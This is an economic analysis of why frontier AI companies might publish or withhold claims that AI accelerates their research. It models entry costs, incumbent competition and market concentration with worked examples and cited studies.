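Secrecy and a head start can protect an innovation as a patent would. Glaeser and Landsman give the example of Henry Ford, whose moving assembly line cut the time needed to build components of the Model T by almost 90%. Ford told competitors about the line, partly to discourage them by showing how low his costs were. But he waited until he was confident of reaching mass production, and a journalist recalled being forbidden to write anything about the new shop before then. More than a decade later, the closest competitor on price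 was still almost 30% more expensive.

Ford eventually showed visitors his methods as well as his results. He could do this because his factory took so long to copy. A software method may spread much faster, which gives an AI company more reason to publish only the result (derived). In the illustration with a turning point of 37.5%, suppose an entrant could copy 25% of the speedup after seeing only the result, but 60% after also seeing the method. Publishing the result alone lowers the entrant's expected profit by 2, while publishing both raises it by 3.6.

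*Discretionary disclosure, spillovers, and competition* (Hughes and Pae, 2015) models an industry leader that, by disclosing an innovation, reveals how much more efficient it has become but also lets a competitor benefit from its research without paying for it. Claiming a speedup while withholding the method is an attempt to reveal the efficiency gain without giving competitors that benefit.

Manufacturers in South Korea made a similar choice when the government relaxed a rule requiring them to break down their production costs. *Breaking it Down* (Berger, Choi and Tomar, 2019) found that companies with distinctive cost structures and large market shares were less willing to keep publishing the details. Managers said in a survey that such details gave competitors an advantage, and companies that withheld them later earned higher gross profits.

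A speedup claim is harder to believe when the company doesn't disclose how it achieved the speedup. In a model by Anton and Yao, an innovator signals its strength by disclosing technical knowledge that a competitor can use. An AI company that wants to keep such knowledge secret needs other proof, such as an outside review like METR's or a series of better products.

Investors also need to know whether the speedup can be copied. In the example with two companies, a cost saving raises the incumbent's profit to 1,600 if the incumbent alone can use it, but only to 900 if the entrant can too. A company therefore benefits if investors and entrants believe its speedup can't be copied, so it has reason to say this whether or not it is true (derived).

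## How the cost of entry changes the prediction

The earlier table for the entry game stopped at an entry cost of 12, where companies withhold all their good news. With the same numbers (a company worth 100 or 60, a harm of 30, an entrant's profit of 20 or nothing, and a prior of 0.4), they publish it again once entry costs more than 20.

| Entry cost K | Good news that companies publish | Value of a company with good news |
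|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | All | 70 |
| 5 to 8 | Half at 5, falling to none at 8 | 70 |
| 8 to 20 | None | 76 |
| Above 20 | All | 100 |

An entrant that has learned nothing expects to earn 0.4 × 20 = 8, so if every company stays silent, the entrant stays out only when K is above 8. An entrant that has read good news expects to earn 20, so when K is above 20 it stays out even after good news. The boundary at 5 also depends on investors. A company with good news gets 70 by publishing, and investors will pay that much for a silent company only if they think there is at least a one-in-four chance that its news is good. An entrant that sees a one-in-four chance of good news expects to earn 0.25 × 20 = 5. If K is below 5, any belief that made silence worth 70 would also lead the entrant to enter.

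Silence protects a company only when its news could change the entrant's decision, and no news can do that if entry is very cheap or very expensive. Disclosure is therefore high when the cost of entry, K, is very low or very high, and low in between. Darrough and Stoughton's results, as Smith summarises them, explain the high disclosure at low K and the drop in the middle. The rise at high K follows from extending the example (derived). When K is between 5 and 20, full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so the drop appears only if outsiders don't assume the worst about a silent company.

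The dip also disappears if D is less than the capital-market gain of 24, because the company then publishes good news at every entry cost.

An incumbent that is unsure of K has a further reason to publish. Let q be the probability that K lies between 8 and 20, the range where publishing brings in an entrant that silence would have kept out. Publishing gains the company 24 but loses it 30q on average, so complete silence is worthwhile only if q is at least 0.8. If entry did twice as much damage, this threshold would fall to 0.4 (derived).

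The U also appears when there are more than two kinds of news. In the earlier example, where values are spread from 0 to 1 and the harm is 0.4, a higher entry cost means a higher trigger. If the entrant cannot randomize its response to silence, companies can hide moderately good news only when the trigger is between 0.4 and about 0.57 (derived). Up to 80% of companies stay silent when the trigger is just above 0.4, and up to 40% when it is close to 0.57. Outside that range, every company publishes.

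### Evidence from company forecasts

*Industry Entry Barriers and Voluntary Disclosure*, a paper from the January 2016 midyear meeting of the American Accounting Association's Financial Accounting and Reporting Section (FARS), tests for this shape in practice. It takes its prediction from the theories of Darrough and Stoughton and of Wagenhofer. It measures barriers by how hard analysts at IBISWorld, a market research company, rate each industry to enter. It measures disclosure by whether and how often managers issued forecasts.

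The paper reports strong evidence of a U. It also predicted that the U would be more likely to appear in industries where new entrants do incumbents more harm, and the data fit this prediction. The second finding is more persuasive, because the worked example has no U when D is small. Companies in well-protected industries might publish more forecasts simply because they are larger, but size would not explain why the pattern depends on how much harm entrants do.

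As of December 2026, no journal appears to have published the paper. The conference abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so companies in the middle of the range might have issued slightly fewer forecasts than the others, or far fewer. The ratings are also an imperfect proxy for K. They reflect regulation and control of scarce inputs as well as cost, and they don't compare the difficulty of entry with what an entrant could earn, so an industry that is hard to enter but extremely profitable could belong on the left side of the U.

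A U-shaped relationship between entry costs and disclosure could reconcile some of the conflicting results from single industries. If American banks were in the middle of the U before states opened their borders, lower entry costs would have moved them to the left and produced the extra press releases that Burks and colleagues found. If entry had previously been impossible, the same reform could have led banks to disclose less. The information technology companies in Pan's dissertation, which disclosed less when start-ups came closer, would fit a move from the right side towards the middle (derived). But almost any single correlation fits somewhere on a U, so a proper test has to cover the whole range of entry costs, as the 2016 paper tried to do.

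### An entrant that needs to know what to build

Oh and Park (2019), in *Potential competition and quality disclosure*, also find that the incumbent stays silent when entry costs are intermediate, but for a different reason. Quality in their model is either high or low, and the incumbent can reveal it at no direct cost. The entrant decides whether to pay the entry cost and, if it enters, chooses its own quality. The two companies then compete on price. The entrant wants to know the incumbent's quality to position its own product.

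Disclosure affects entry only when the cost of entry is intermediate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the entrant earns 10 if its quality differs from the incumbent's and nothing if the two match. If it knows the incumbent's quality, it can choose the other quality and earn 10. If it thinks either quality is equally likely, it expects to earn 5 whichever it chooses. If entry costs between 5 and 10, it enters only if the incumbent discloses its quality. Below 5 it enters even without disclosure, and above 10 it never enters.

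In Oh and Park's equilibrium, the incumbent makes its quality unpredictable and the entrant enters only some of the time. If the entrant does enter, the incumbent reveals its quality because it can no longer prevent entry. When entry costs are moderate, the model has no equilibrium in which the incumbent discloses before entry. This result is stronger than in the entry game, where full disclosure remains possible. Oh and Park also find that a law requiring disclosure would increase entry and raise the incumbent's expected quality.

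A speedup claim could guide an entrant in a similar way if it names the work that AI has accelerated. For example, an entrant that learns an incumbent's agents are excellent at making code run faster but poor at choosing research directions can better judge which products to avoid competing with (derived).

Intermediate entry costs can affect an incumbent's fees and the openness of its model as well as its disclosure. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a case where a second developer must pay to enter, and does so only if it would win the customer and earn more than its entry cost. Under certain conditions, when that cost is intermediate, the incumbent sets its fees and openness to keep the second developer out rather than compete with it after entry. This result supports the logic of the U, but the thresholds are uncalibrated, so it doesn't show where an AI company lies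 on the curve.

### What it costs to enter frontier AI

A company could enter by training a model that matches the leaders, by building on *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, or by serving a single niche. Only a company that matches the leaders strictly competes at the frontier, but the others can still take customers from incumbents.

Estimates of the cost of one frontier training run differ widely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts data from the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) uses about $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026.

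Final training runs are a small part of what a company spends on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of this went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At the same ratio, a company whose final run costs $1.5 billion would spend about $15 billion on R&D compute (derived).

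A follower may be able to skip many of those experiments because it can see what worked. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the listing documents of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in the year-long periods examined. A company that experiments less should devote a larger share of its spending to final runs. MiniMax's share was about 23%, more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only 12%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

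K is also smaller than a company's total spending, because customers may pay for some of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but it had $17 billion in revenue. By the end of June it had used up only about $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, according to prospectus figures that thezvi quotes.

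A newcomer would probably need more than that, because Anthropic started when training was much cheaper. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion. An entrant that built its own one-gigawatt data centre would need about $38 billion up front, though it could rent instead. A plausible range for K is therefore $10 billion to $50 billion (derived). The lower end assumes the entrant soon finds paying customers.

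Competition authorities also see high barriers to entry. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes model development as highly oligopolistic because of its entry costs. The French competition authority has focused on access to computing power, cloud services, data, energy and talent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Yet the OECD's count of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8. These eight did not necessarily match the leaders, because a developer can qualify with a cheap model that performs well below the best.

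Matsuoka estimates that reaching the previous frontier by building on open weights costs tens of millions of dollars, about a fortieth of the cost of a frontier run. One possible starting point is GLM-5.2, which has been publicly downloadable since June 2026. It matches or beats leading closed models on long coding and agent tasks, at about a sixth of the price.

The cost of serving customers may be the larger obstacle for such an entrant. Matsuoka estimates that a company buying new hardware in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to move a given amount of data through memory as an incumbent using chips it has already written off. Moving data through memory is the main constraint when a model generates text. The incumbent can profitably set a price between its own cost and the entrant's, and the entrant would then lose money for as long as it used that hardware, even if its model was cheap to train.

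A niche entrant can avoid training a large model by paying for access to someone else's. OECD (2025) suggests AI may lower entry barriers in the markets that use it and let smaller companies operate efficiently. But niches have no standard entry cost, and serving one can still become a large business. Cognition, which sells AI tools to programmers, raised more than $2 billion in September 2026 and had about $900 million in annualised revenue, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

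### Where each kind of entry falls

An entry cost of $50 billion may be prohibitive or trivial, depending on what the entrant expects to earn. In the worked example, the prediction changes at entry costs of 25%, 40% and 100% of the entrant's profit after good news. These percentages depend on the example's invented values, prior and harm, so applying them to frontier AI is only an illustration.

Current profits suggest a modest reward for entry. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* puts Anthropic's operating profit at $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. Ten years at that rate would total about $39 billion. Even that may be optimistic, because the operating margin fell from 8% to −3% in the next quarter, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Investors evidently expect much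 more, since they valued the company at about $1.1 trillion in its November share sale. An entrant hoping to build a business a little under a tenth as valuable would expect a reward of about $100 billion.

| Entry cost | Good news if the entrant expects $39 billion | Good news if the entrant expects $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Withhold about half | Publish |
| $30 billion | Withhold | Withhold about 64% |
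| $50 billion | Publish | Withhold |

An entrant that wants to match the leaders could therefore plausibly fall almost anywhere on the U (derived). Even an entry cost of $50 billion would be low enough to put it on the left side if it hoped to build a business a third as valuable as Anthropic. This uncertainty favours disclosure, because in the example complete silence was the better choice only if the incumbent was at least 80% sure that K lay in the middle. An incumbent that expected a new competitor to do much more damage would need less certainty to stay silent.

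The prediction is clearer for companies building on open weights. If serving the mass market is profitable, their low entry cost puts them on the left side, where they will enter whatever an incumbent publishes. If prices are too low for them to recover even tens of millions of dollars, they are on the right side and will stay out. Either way, an incumbent has little reason to hide a speedup from them (derived).

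Niche entrants are also unlikely to deter an incumbent from disclosing a speedup, because they often do it little harm. Many pay for access to an incumbent's models, so their entry brings it revenue even if it also takes some customers. A speedup claim may even discourage them from entering. A start-up planning to sell a tool for one kind of office work has less reason to enter if it expects next year's general-purpose model to do the same job (derived).

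### When the speedup lowers the cost of entry

So far, the news has not affected the cost of entry, K. But a speedup that entrants can copy may reduce K, because entrants must pay for research staff. Suppose K is 22, so that entry is unprofitable whatever the news, and staff account for 20% of K. If AI halves the cost of staff, K falls by 2.2 to 19.8. Good news would now bring in the entrant, so the incumbent stays silent instead of publishing (derived).

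A staff share of 20% is reasonable for a smaller developer. Staff made up about 15% of total expenses at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At Anthropic, computing and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion in operating expenses that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so staff made up at most 42%. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing earlier frontier models. These are shares of existing companies' spending, and an entrant might need a different mix.

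The saving changes the outcome only if K was already close to 20. If staff account for 20% of K, halving staff costs cuts K by a tenth, which brings it down to 20 or less only if it started at about 22.2 or less. Even if AI made staff free, that would cut K by a fifth, so K would still have to start at 25 or less.

At the other end of the U, a similar saving can lead the incumbent to disclose more. If K falls from 5.5 to 4.95, incumbents go from withholding about 57% of their good news to publishing all of it. This happens only if K falls whether or not the incumbent makes a claim, as it would if entrants were already using AI models they could buy. If entrants learn how to save the money only from the claim, K stays at 5.5 while the incumbent is silent, so the incumbent has the same reason to withhold as before (derived).

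Copying can reduce an entrant's other costs too. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a competitor that enters through *distillation*, which means training its own AI model on outputs it buys from the incumbent. A competitor that gets its training data elsewhere pays more or accepts lower quality. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. In the distillation paper, the copying competitor is also a paying customer, so part of its entry cost becomes revenue for the incumbent, which slightly offsets the harm from entry (derived).

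### Whether computing power becomes the scarcer input

The argument that speedups make entry cheaper assumes the price of everything else stays the same. But AI agents need computing power to run, and so do the experiments they design. If every company replaces staff with agents, part of the wage bill becomes a computing bill, and competition for chips could push up the price of computing. In the example where K falls from 22 to 19.8, the costs other than staff are 17.6. If they rose by just over 1%, K would stay above 20 and the incumbent would still publish. If they rose by 12.5%, the increase would cancel the saving on staff (derived).

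Computing power was already scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that record capital spending of nearly $700 billion for the year was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Anthropic ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher cost than under its long-term contracts.

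An entrant with enough money may still have to wait for computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. An entrant that read a speedup claim today and had to wait as long would start well behind the company that made the claim.

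A speedup might also raise the standard entrants must meet. Better research methods make it cheaper to match last year's models, but the leaders can use the same methods while spending more on the next ones. Matsuoka assumes that the computing power in a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year while its unit cost falls by 25%. The cost of a run then grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year, from $1.5 billion in 2026 to about $18 billion in 2030. If a memory shortage limits the fall in unit cost to 10% a year, the 2030 figure is $38 billion. Meanwhile, the cost of matching the previous frontier falls towards $5 million.

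These scenarios rest on assumed growth rates, and a large advance in algorithms could make frontier runs cheaper. If the two costs do diverge, companies building on open weights would move further left on the U, and those trying to match the leaders would move right unless the expected reward grew just as fast. Incumbents would then have less reason to hide a speedup from either group (derived).

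The timing of the memory shortage offers a possible test. Matsuoka expects substantial new memory production only in 2027 and 2028, and estimates that the cost disadvantage of buying new hardware will narrow to about 1.9 times in 2027 before widening again. If the shortage now keeps out companies that want to match the leaders, incumbents should be fairly open about speedups while it lasts and become quieter as capacity gets easier to buy (derived). If companies are entering despite the shortage, the extra capacity should not change what incumbents publish.

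## How a small number of incumbents changes the prediction

The worked examples so far have a single incumbent, so an entrant learns nothing new unless that company discloses something. The United States alone has at least five frontier AI incumbents: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A disclosure by any one of them can attract an entrant that the others would rather keep away, and each must also consider how the others will use what it publishes.

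### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five companies of equal size score 2,000. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five companies used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Company | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
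|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10% |

These shares give an HHI of about 2,220 (derived), which is between the values for five and four equal-sized companies. The estimate for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is especially uncertain. If its true figure is at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the HHI is about 2,450.

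The data cover only American developers so far, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). They also count the chips a company uses, whether or not it owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. An entrant may care more about who could rent it chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five large American technology companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Google is therefore both an incumbent and a leading supplier of the computing power an entrant needs.

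Revenue looks much more concentrated. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.96 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. If these two were the whole market, the HHI would be about 5,330. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the two companies' combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and including them would lower the index to between 4,400 and 4,500 (derived). That still leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, whose income from frontier models is hard to separate from their parent companies' other income. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* gives Anthropic and OpenAI 89% of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups, but that figure has the same gap.

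The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI has counted only its own share of some such sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic paid these partners about 8% of its 2025 revenue. Subtracting 8% from Anthropic's revenue for its latest quarter would lower the two-company index slightly, to about 5,240.

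A more serious problem is that the index can stay high while companies compete fiercely. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic's reported growth rates imply that it was still about $1 billion behind in the first quarter of 2026, but by the second it was well ahead. Although Anthropic overtook OpenAI, the two-company index changed little, from about 5,040 in the first quarter to about 5,350 in the second.

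Ranking the companies by usage might change the order again. *Anthropic Is Public* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens are a better measure of leadership than revenue. He says OpenAI charges less per token and is gaining share. He has a stake in that conclusion, but counting tokens would avoid the differences in accounting. Epoch AI ranks Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third among business customers, though it does not take the market shares behind that ranking at face value.

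All of these measures show a market with a few large companies, but none shows how easily another could join them.

### Silence as a shared good

When several incumbents face the same potential entrant, each benefits from the others' silence. The following example extends the earlier entry game to two incumbents. It is derived here, not taken from Darrough and Stoughton.

Each incumbent has a 40% chance of good news, independently of the other. As before, an incumbent is worth 100 with good news and 60 with bad news, and entry reduces each incumbent's value by 30. Entering costs 12. The entrant can afford to imitate only one incumbent, and earns 20 if that incumbent's news is good and nothing if it is bad.

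If both incumbents stay silent whatever their news, the entrant expects to earn 8 by imitating either one, so it stays out. If one of them publishes good news, the entrant imitates that company and earns 20. It doesn't need to know anything about the other, which loses 30 all the same. An incumbent with good news therefore faces these values, if investors read nothing into silence:

| What the other incumbent has done | Value if silent | Value if it publishes |
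|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 76 | 70 |
| Published good news and brought in the entrant | 46 | 70 |

A company with good news does better by staying silent as long as the other company is silent too. Once the other discloses, entry will happen anyway, and silence only keeps investors from learning the good news. One disclosure can therefore lead every company with good news to publish. Investors then conclude that any company still silent has bad news. A company with bad news loses the most, because its value falls from 76, when everyone was silent, to 30.

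With two incumbents, it is stable for both companies to always stay silent, and also for both to publish. With one incumbent at this entry cost, full disclosure was stable only if outsiders treated silence as bad news, and it failed the perfect sequential test. With two, it no longer depends on outsiders reading silence that way. A company that expects the other to publish any good news faces a 40% chance of entry even if it stays silent itself. Silence is then worth 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 46 = 64 on average, less than the 70 from publishing. Full disclosure now passes the test because a company with good news would not gain by unexpectedly staying silent.

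With two incumbents, a company with good news should speak first if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to publish good news, because at 20% the expected value of silence (76 − 0.2 × 30) equals the 70 it would get from speaking first. With five incumbents, a company should stay silent only if the chance that at least one of the other four speaks is below 20%. If they decide independently and are equally likely to speak, each must be less than about 5.4% likely to do so. Silence is therefore easier to sustain between two companies than among five.

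One company with less to lose is also enough to break the silence. If one company would lose only 20 to entry while the other would still lose 30, the first publishes its good news, as in the example with one incumbent. The prediction therefore depends on the smallest harm that any incumbent with good news would suffer, rather than the average (derived). A company that urgently needs money could break the silence for the same reason.

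An entrant does less harm to each incumbent when several companies already share the market. In the earlier example where companies choose how much to produce, one entrant cuts a monopolist's profit from 900 to 400, a loss of 56%. If there are already five companies, a sixth cuts each one's profit from 100 to about 73, a loss of 27%. The entrant also earns less, so the same entry cost is a greater obstacle. Both effects give incumbents less reason to hide good news (derived).

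Two of the example's assumptions may make silence look more effective than it is. One is that the entrant can imitate only one company. If it could try both methods and keep the better one, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one good method. Its expected profit would then be 12.8, enough for it to enter even if both companies stayed silent. If it could try the methods of five incumbents, its chance of finding a good one would be 92%.

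The other assumption is that the incumbents' news is independent. Companies that train similar models on similar chips will often have similar results, so investors who see one company's good news would think better of the others. If *r* is the correlation between the two companies' news, a silent company is worth 46 + 24*r* after the other's disclosure brings in the entrant. At a correlation of 0.5 that is 58, which still leaves a reason to disclose. At a correlation of 1 it is 70, and the second company gains nothing by disclosing because investors can already infer its news from the first company's disclosure. A run would then be hard to observe, even though outsiders had learned both companies' news.

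Published theory gives some support to the idea that companies disclose less when there are fewer of them. *Voluntary Disclosure Along Business Cycles* (Bertomeu and Liang, 2014) models companies that sometimes learn about coming demand before their competitors do, and finds that nondisclosure is common in industries that are highly concentrated or where capital is cheap. Frontier AI is concentrated but needs enormous amounts of capital, so it meets the first condition more clearly than the second. By contrast, *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information* finds that rivals are likely to disclose their costs voluntarily, and that when they compete on quantity, this raises investment but lowers profits, so companies can end up disclosing even when all of them would prefer silence.

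Anthropic's essay and OpenAI's figures could be the start of a series of disclosures, though Google and Meta have not joined in. The incumbents may also not have been keeping silent in the first place, if entrants were already planning to enter.

### What rivals do with the news

The run in the example assumes that only an entrant can use the news. But existing rivals can use it too, which gives a company a reason to stay quiet even after entry has become certain.

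Cheynel and Ziv (2020), in *On Market Concentration and Disclosure*, derive the proprietary cost from a model in which companies choose how much to produce. They find that it is higher when there are more competitors and when products are closer substitutes. The earlier demand numbers illustrate why. Suppose buyers will pay 30 more per unit, only one company knows it, and competitors that hear nothing assume demand is unchanged.

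| Companies in the market | Profit if it keeps the news secret | Profit if it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,225 | 900 |
| Three | 900 | 506 |
| Four | 729 | 324 |

Publishing cuts the company's profit by 27% when it has one competitor and by 56% when it has three, because each competitor that learns the news expands (derived). The absolute loss grows more slowly, from 325 to 405, and starts to shrink when there are more than four companies.

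By this logic, having few incumbents should make disclosure less damaging to the company. But frontier models are often close substitutes, which should make it more damaging. The model also allows more than one outcome. Matsuno (2024) reports in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage* that Cheynel and Ziv find full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even though it puts the company at a disadvantage.

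In Matsuno's own model, a leader privately learns about demand, chooses how much to produce and decides whether to publish its production plan. A follower then chooses its own output. Publishing commits the leader to its plan, which normally helps it, because a follower that sees a large plan produces less. But a large plan also suggests that demand is strong, which encourages the follower to produce more. A leader that had to publish would shrink its plan to make demand look weak, so much that it would earn less than the follower.

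If the leader can choose whether to publish its production plan, it does so only when demand is weak. It publishes less often when the two companies' products are closer substitutes. If it also cares about its share price, it may publish only when demand is middling, which is the reverse of the gap in Wagenhofer's model. Publishing only the best news is never an equilibrium, because a company that cared mainly about its share price could copy the production plan of a company with better news.

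Large orders for computing power resemble such production plans. They may make a speedup claim a stronger deterrent, but they also reveal that the company expects strong demand. Which effect is stronger depends on whether competitors already knew about the demand (derived).

In their laboratory experiments, Ackert and colleagues directly compared common and firm-specific news. The manager and the competitor had the same production cost in half of the sessions and unrelated costs in the other half. The theory behind the experiments, a 1995 model by Mandira Sankar, predicts that a manager who might be uninformed will hide low costs shared by both companies but publish low costs that apply only to the manager's company. The table shows how often informed managers disclosed each cost, averaged over all sessions.

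| Manager's cost per unit | Both companies have the same cost | Only the manager has this cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (good news) | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 57% | 52% |
| 6 (bad news) | 81% | 42% |

Managers hid good news about the shared cost much more often than bad news. Competitors reacted as the theory predicts, producing more when they learned the shared cost was 2 and less when they learned it was 6. With firm-specific news, neither managers nor competitors showed a clear pattern. The experiments therefore support the prediction that a company will hide a speedup its rivals could share, but not that it will publish one its rivals couldn't share (derived). One reason may be that managers saw little reaction from competitors to firm-specific news and stopped caring what they disclosed.

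Companies may also want rivals to read their disclosures. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, found that American companies put more detail in their financial disclosures after enforcement against cartels increased, as one would expect if companies that could no longer collude in private used public statements instead. A small group of AI companies could use speedup claims similarly, for example to show that none of them needs to cut prices to keep up (derived), though there is no evidence that they do.

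A disclosure rule would bind all the incumbents at once. In 2000, Hwang and Kirby modelled incumbents that disclose their costs to one another while facing an entrant that does not have to disclose its own. More disclosure reduced the incumbents' expected output, and it usually increased their expected profits and left consumers worse off, even after allowing for entry. OpenAI's call for a disclosure rule could therefore serve the incumbents' interests as well as the public's (derived). The comparison is loose because Hwang and Kirby studied costs, while news of a speedup that others can copy is relevant to every firm. Their entrant was also exempt, whereas a rule for all frontier developers would cover an entrant once it became a frontier developer.

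### Checking one company against another

With several incumbents, an entrant can compare what they reveal. In 1991, Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey extended the theory of limit pricing, in which one incumbent uses its price to discourage entry, to several incumbents that all know the industry's costs. The entrant sees each company's price. If only one company sets a misleading price, the entrant can detect the deception from the others' prices. Companies that cannot coordinate their deception then have no reason to give up profit for it, so they set the same prices as they would if the entrant knew the industry's costs.

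The same logic applies to speedup claims that no one can check directly. Suppose outsiders think there is a 40% chance that AI greatly speeds up research at every company. If it does, every company says so. If it does not, each company has a 50% chance of exaggerating to please investors. One company's claim then raises the probability from 40% to about 57%, and a matching claim from a second company raises it to about 73%. In the example with an entry cost of 12, the threshold for entering against a single incumbent is 60%, so one claim would not bring the entrant in but two would (derived). If the second company instead admits that it has seen no large speedup, the entrant knows that the first one exaggerated.

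Checking one company's claim against another's is useful only to the extent that the companies are independent. If both exaggerate whenever investors are enthusiastic about AI, a second claim adds little. The companies also use different measures. Anthropic reports lines of code and OpenAI reports agent-workdays, so neither figure can be used to confirm or contradict the other.

When news is firm-specific, by contrast, one company's speedup does not show whether another has one. But a lead is relative, so an entrant can't judge it from one company's figures. A claim of fivefold research speed is a strong deterrent if the other incumbents report 1.5-fold, but a weak one if they all report fivefold, because the method has then evidently spread. Companies that want to deter entrants with a private lead would therefore prefer their rivals' figures to be low or unpublished (derived).

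### Whether concentration measures competition

Empirical findings are mixed on whether companies with fewer rivals disclose more. Li's 2010 study is the most relevant because Li tried to separate existing competitors from potential ones. Li studied the profit and capital spending forecasts issued by American companies that stock analysts followed. For each industry, Li combined nine variables into separate measures of potential competition, existing competition and profitability. The variables included the size of companies' plant, their research spending, the number of companies and the market share of the four largest. In measuring potential competition, Li treated heavy investment as a barrier to entry.

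Potential competition increased the number of forecasts, while existing competition reduced it. Competition also made forecasts less biased, mainly by reducing optimism about profits and pessimism about investment. These relationships were weaker for industry leaders, which Li attributes to weaker competitive pressure on them. Li found no sign that past disclosure predicted later competition, which would have suggested that causation ran the other way.

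Li's two main results conflict when applied to frontier AI. Enormous investment would give the industry a low score for potential competition, which predicts fewer disclosures, while the small number of existing rivals predicts more. The leading companies should respond less to either kind of competition (derived). The forecasts Li studies are also a different kind of disclosure from a speedup claim.

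Karuna (2010), in *Discussion of The impact of product market competition*, considers Li's findings inconclusive because each competition variable can reflect both the threat from new entrants and the threat from existing rivals. Heavy research spending, for instance, could keep new companies out or be a way for existing companies to compete with one another. For AI companies, it is plainly both (derived).

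In *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy*, Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2014) used US Census concentration figures and found that companies in more concentrated industries issued fewer and shorter-range forecasts and received lower disclosure ratings from analysts. This is hard to reconcile with Li's result on existing rivals. When companies in concentrated industries raised money, they preferred private sales of securities, which have few disclosure requirements, to public share offerings. OpenAI's large private funding rounds fit that pattern, but Anthropic's record public offering does not.

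Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Li measured concentration with Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies, while the Census also counts private ones. *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2009) reports a correlation of only 13% between Compustat and Census measures. The Federal Reserve (2023) also describes Compustat as poorly suited to studying concentration, at least in manufacturing.

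Li used Compustat because the Census figures covered only manufacturing and only one year of the sample. But an industry that looks concentrated in Compustat may be in decline, with few public companies left, and struggling companies usually disclose less. Li argued that this would hide the result rather than create it, and also checked the findings with another statistical method.

Data on public companies can be badly misleading about frontier AI. Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, such data would have left out the two companies that earn the most from selling frontier models directly. The data now include Anthropic but still omit OpenAI, and they record Google's and Meta's AI work as part of much larger businesses.

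Concentration would be ambiguous even with better data. An industry can have few companies because nobody else can afford to enter, or because price competition has driven the weaker ones out. Disclosure poses little risk to companies in the first case but may pose a lot in the second. *Linking industry concentration to proprietary costs and disclosure* (Lang and Sul, 2014) lists three problems with this research: theory does not make strong predictions, the relevant aspects of concentration are hard to measure, and it is hard to identify which disclosures would help a competitor.

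*Multidimensional Competition and Corporate Disclosure* separates the competition a company faces from the competition in its industry to reduce the second problem. Its evidence from American manufacturers is consistent with company-level competition making disclosure more costly and industry-level competition encouraging disclosure, partly to deter entrants. The paper also allows the relationship between competition and disclosure to change direction as competition increases, as the U-shaped relationship with entry costs would require.

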